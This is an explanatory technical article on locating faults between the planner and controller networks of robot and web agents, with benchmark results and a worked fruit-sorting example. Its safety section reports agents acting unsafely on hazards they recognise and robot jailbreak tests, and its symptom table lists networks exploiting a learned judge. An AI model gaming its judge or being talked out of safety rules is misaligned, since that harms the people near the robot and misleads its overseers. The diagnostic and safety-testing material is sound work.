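The builder should first measure the agent's overall success rate on the intended tasks, with the agent running at its normal speed. Each trial should start from a recorded scene so that later tests can repeat it. The program should also log every message between the networks, with the time of the camera image on which the message was based.

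The number of trials determines how small a difference the later tests can detect. For a success rate $p$ over $n$ trials, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a success rate of 60%, this is 11 percentage points for 20 trials and 3.5 points for 200.

A good overall score can hide a fault if the scenes are predictable. The introduction to Microsoft's *AsgardBench*, a benchmark of household tasks, points out that an agent may seem to use what it perceives when the usual steps just happen to work. Some trials should therefore require different steps, for example because the mug the robot is asked to wash is already clean.

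### Supplying the correct answer

Next, the builder replaces one network's output with the correct answer and leaves the rest of the agent unchanged. The builder can substitute an accurate list of objects for the perception network's description, or a person can type the subgoals or steer the arm in place of the controller. If success rises a lot, errors in that output were causing many of the failures. A small rise is harder to interpret, because a second fault further along may still make the same trials fail. In TaskFrame, the Minecraft agent, correct goals helped only slightly because the controller made most of the errors.

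Google DeepMind replaced the controller in this way when it tested its planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes tests in which the planner directed a real VLA, a simulated VLA and a person steering a robot remotely. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) reports scores of 60.0%, 42.9% and 74.0%, respectively. Even with a person steering, the score was about a quarter short of 100%, so the controller wasn't the only problem. The 74.0% score may overstate the planner's ability, because a person can guess what a vague command means and a VLA often can't.

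### Planner and controller apart and together

*RoboHiMan* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of test to a whole benchmark. It builds simulated tasks from ten basic skills, such as opening a drawer. The composed tasks combine several skills, for instance taking a box of jelly out of a drawer and putting it in a cupboard. Most versions also change something about the scene, such as the colours, lighting or camera position.

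The agents were tested in three ways. In the first, the controller received the whole instruction without a planner. In the second, the two networks were tested separately. The planner had to name the current subtask from recorded images, and the controller received subtasks from a rule-based program that used annotations of the correct steps. In the third, the learned planner and the controller worked together.

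Without a planner, all four controllers tested scored close to zero on composed tasks. The table shows the other results for one of them, RVT-2, with a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL model as the planner. Both networks were trained on the largest of four datasets, which included demonstrations of 4 of the 12 basic composed tasks.

| Test | Single skills | Composed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planner alone, correct subtasks | 61.0% | 30.5% |
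| Controller with the rule-based program, success | 60.3% | 39.5% |
| Planner and controller together, success | 31.6% | 1.3% |

Replacing the rule-based program with the learned planner lowered the score on composed tasks by 38.2 points. A rough calculation shows why the drop is so large. If a task needs three subtasks and the planner gets each one right 30.5% of the time, it gets all three right 0.305³, or about 2.8%, of the time. Multiplying that by the controller's 39.5% success rate gives 1.1%, close to the measured result.

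By the same calculation, the agent would succeed on less than 3% of tasks even with a perfect controller, so the planner should be repaired first. The agent would still fail more than 60% of composed tasks after that, because the controller fails that often even when given correct subtasks. The rule-based program also switches subtasks at the right moment, so the 38.2 points may reflect errors in timing as well as in the choice of subtask.

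On a real robot, π0.5 completed 17.5% of composed tasks without a planner and 47.5% with human-written subtasks. With disturbances such as extra objects or a person interfering, the rates fell to 10.0% and 27.5%. These results show how much correct subtasks can help, but a learned planner might not supply them.

### Swapping networks and altering messages

A builder who has saved copies of the networks from different stages of training can run each planner with each controller, as in ORCHID's pairing test. If a new controller works worse than an old one under the same planner, something in its latest training did harm. The swap doesn't show what went wrong, since training may have changed the controller's movements, its response to wording and its use of the image all at once. If the networks exchange latent vectors, a mixed pair may also fail only because the meaning of the vectors has changed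 since the older copy was saved.

Altering the message is a more specific test. The builder can reword a command without changing its meaning, and if the robot then does something different, the controller depends too much on wording. The builder can also name a different object in the command. The controller isn't using the message if the robot still does the same thing as before. Empty or nonsensical commands are less informative, since the controller may fail only because it has never received one.

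### Adding delay and comparing scene reports

To test timing, the builder adds delay to the camera images and to the planner's messages in separate runs. If a small extra delay sharply lowers the success rate, the existing delay may already be causing failures. In simulation, the builder can check this by pausing the simulated world while the networks compute. If the success rate then rises, timing is at least part of the problem. A small drop from added delay doesn't rule out a timing problem with faster objects. Training with random delays can make an agent tolerate delay, but only within the range used in training.

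The planner and the controller can each report on the same few facts about the scene, as in ConPAct. If their reports contradict each other more often before failures than at other times, that is a sign of state mismatch. The builder should compare the number of contradictions per report, so that long attempts don't distort the result. To confirm the cause, the builder can give both networks the correct facts and measure success again. This test can miss errors that both networks share, because their reports will still match.

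### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The fruit-sorting robot gets 200 trials with one fruit each. It places the fruit correctly in 120 of them, so it fails 40% of the time. According to the log, the planner named the right fruit and plate in 192 trials. In a separate test with commands from its own training data, the controller succeeded about 90% of the time. So both networks seem fine on their own.

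1. The builder gives the planner a correct list of objects. The robot now places 124 fruits, a difference that could easily be chance, so the description isn't the main problem.
2. A person types the correct commands, using sentences from the controller's training data. The robot places 178, so something about the planner's commands causes most of the failures.
3. The builder keeps the planner's choices but changes their wording. "Set the banana down on the yellow dish" becomes "put the banana on the yellow plate". The robot places 170.
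4. The builder repeats the trials with a copy of the controller from before its last fine-tuning, using both wordings.

| Controller | Planner's wording | Training wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 150 of 200 | 154 of 200 |
| After fine-tuning | 120 of 200 | 170 of 200 |

5. The builder adds 200 milliseconds of delay, and the robot places 116, again within chance. The scene reports contradict each other equally often in successful and failed trials.

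The fault is in the connection between the planner and the controller, which is the sentence the planner sends. Rewording that sentence gains 50 fruits with the fine-tuned controller and only 4 with the older one, so the fine-tuning made the controller sensitive to wording. The fine-tuning also improved the movements, because the fine-tuned controller does better than the older one when the wording is familiar. Returning to the older controller would lose that improvement, so the builder should instead repeat the fine-tuning with several wordings for each command and, until then, limit the planner to familiar sentences.

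The 80 failures divide roughly into 50 from wording, 8 from wrong choices and 22 that remain even with ideal commands. The difference between 170 and 178 is too small to trust by itself, but it matches the 8 wrong commands in the log. The division assumes that no trial had two faults.

### Common symptoms and repairs

| Symptom | Likely mismatch | Confirming test | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
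| Both networks do well alone but fail together | Unfamiliar wording or format | Reword the commands, keeping their meaning | Train the controller on varied commands |
| The robot does the same thing whatever the command | Controller ignores the message | Name a different object | Restore steerability; add contrasting examples |
| The robot keeps stopping short of the subgoal | Subgoal out of reach | Substitute subgoals the controller has reached before | Train both networks on joint attempts |
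| The arm reaches for an object's old position | Outdated image or message | Keep the objects still, then add delay | Compute faster; train with delays |
| The action would suit a different scene | State mismatch | Compare reports, then supply correct facts | Recheck disputed facts; add a sensor |
| The robot repeats finished steps or leaves steps unfinished | Termination rule misjudges progress | Let a person decide when each step ends | Improve the detector or change the timer |
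| The predicted or judged score rises but real success doesn't | Network exploits a world model or judge | Score real attempts independently | Retrain on new attempts; limit changes to the policy |

Judging a task's progress is hard even for recent planners. Utomo reports that ER 2 matched video frames to the correct one of five completion stages 57.4% of the time, more often than the other models compared. It did better at deciding whether a task had succeeded, scoring 82.4% on video.

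An agent can also tell some types of fault apart while it is working. *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Framework for Robust Multi-Robot Manipulation* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate checker that compares images from before and after each action. If a grasp slips, the checker has the same robot try again without changing the overall plan. If the object is out of reach, the checker sends the problem back to the planner, which can assign the step to another robot. As long as the checker identifies the cause correctly, the robot doesn't repeat a movement that can't work.

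### Where web agents fail

Language-model agents that operate websites divide their work in a similar way. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) tested planning, execution and replanning separately on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. The same language model wrote a list of subgoals, turned each one into clicks and typing, and could revise the plan once if a subgoal failed.

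To test execution, Aghzal and colleagues gave three small models plans derived from human experts' annotations. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano completed only 36.4% of tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 17.3%. A better planner could therefore solve only part of the problem, and the researchers identify execution as the main bottleneck.

The model's own plans worked nearly as well as the human ones when it wrote them in PDDL, a formal language for stating what each step requires and changes. Plans in ordinary English did worse. They averaged 5.5 subgoals, compared with 4.4 in PDDL and 3.0 in the human plans, and 29.4% of their steps matched nothing in the human plan.

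During execution, about a third of all actions changed nothing on the page, and 32.0% of the jumps to a web address led to pages that didn't exist. When the model had to write out both the action and its target, 34.0% of its actions were invalid. When it chose from a numbered list of possible actions, only 2.0% were invalid, but it tended to choose arbitrarily when it was unsure. Aghzal and colleagues recommend giving the model a way to signal uncertainty or ask for a new plan.

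One round of replanning improved success substantially, although the revised plans were less similar to the human plans than the first plans were. Plans can therefore become easier to carry out while scoring lower on similarity to a reference plan.

The study used small models that received web pages as text, so larger models or models that use screenshots may fail differently. GPT-5 nano also judged whether tasks had succeeded, including those it had attempted itself, and only some of the results were checked by hand.

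### Why studies blame different networks

The web study found that execution was the main problem, while the ConPAct study found a state mismatch in 85.0% of failed game attempts. These results differ partly because the studies categorize failures differently. If the planner correctly tells the controller to put the lime on the green plate, but the controller mistakes the yellow plate for the green one, the web study would count an execution failure because the subgoal was right and the action was wrong. The ConPAct study would count a state mismatch because the two networks interpreted the scene differently. In the web study, Aghzal and colleagues attribute many execution failures to misread pages and poor tracking of what had already happened.

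The studies also measured different things. The game study counted the failures that contained a mismatch, whereas the web study supplied good plans and measured how many tasks still failed. A fault can be present in most failures without causing most of them, so the two percentages don't contradict each other. Giving the web agents correct facts about each page would show how many of their execution failures come from misreading it.

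*RoboHiMan* also differs from the web study, in that the planner was the main problem. Both agents had weak controllers, with similar success rates of 39.5% and 36.4% even when given good plans. But only the robot also had a very weak planner. When the agents used their own plans, the robot's success rate fell to 1.3%, whereas the web agent's fell only slightly with PDDL. The bottleneck therefore depends on the particular pair of networks, and a builder can't infer it from a study of another agent.

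### Safety across the networks

A safety rule must pass through the same connections as any other instruction. For a robot to stop when somebody comes near, one network must detect the person, the planner must apply the rule, the message must reach the controller, and the controller must stop the arm in time. A planner that can explain the rule perfectly covers only one of these steps.

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes two benchmarks that show the problem. In AgentSafe, many agents recognised a hazard but didn't plan and act safely in response. In SafeAgentBench, even the most cautious of eight agents refused only 10% of openly hazardous tasks.

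*IS-Bench* (2025) instead traces the fault to recognising risks. Its household agents could mostly follow safety conditions listed in the prompt, but often failed to recognise risks by themselves. Prompting agents to reason about safety raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for taking precautions before a risky step from 30.3% to 62.9%, but also made agents complete fewer tasks. A builder should therefore report safety and task success together, because an agent can break fewer safety rules by doing less.

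### Google DeepMind's safety tests

Google DeepMind introduced the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. It tests how safely a planner directs a VLA. Hansen and Xu list four abilities: enforcing safety constraints, monitoring the surroundings, judging whether a task is physically possible, and asking a person for clarification.

According to Utomo, the announcement leaves the ASIMOV-Agentic scores to a separate safety technical report. Utomo does reproduce the company's results on two other safety tests.

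| Model | Follows safety instructions | Human proximity, one metre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |

ER 2 did much better than its predecessor, which had done worse than both general-purpose models. Hansen and Xu also report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only when the area was clear. They don't give the number of trials or the stopping distance.

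These scores measure the planner, and the whole robot may be less safe. Suppose the planner responds correctly to 93% of approaches and the controller stops in time in 95% of those cases (an invented figure). The robot then stops in time in 0.93 × 0.95, or about 88%, of approaches. Timing could lower this figure further. Utomo notes that the streaming version of ER 2 accepts one image per second. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second can cross the whole one-metre zone between two images.

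A developer's benchmark also can't cover every robot and workplace. Builders can pair ER 2 with VLAs that Google DeepMind has never tested with it. In its model card, the company tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transport. Its earlier page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

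*Autonomous Robotics Compliance* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient. The benchmark tests a model's behaviour but doesn't certify the complete system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a newer Google DeepMind robot model in November. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that the company also published ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests resistance to attempts to talk a robot system out of its safety rules. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of these attempts. At that rate, about one attempt in 200 succeeds, which matters if an attacker can keep trying. The same article reports a 96% success rate in a pick-and-pack pilot at Mercedes-Benz. That figure covers a complete system at a real site, but it measures finished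 work, not safety.

A builder can find weak points in a safety rule with the same substitutions that locate other faults. Sending the stop command directly to the controller shows how quickly the robot stops without planner error. Delaying that command shows how long the planner can take to issue it. Sending the controller an unsafe command the planner should have refused shows whether anything else stops the movement. If nothing does, the robot needs a separate safeguard, such as a safety-rated sensor that cuts power to the arm without involving any of the networks.
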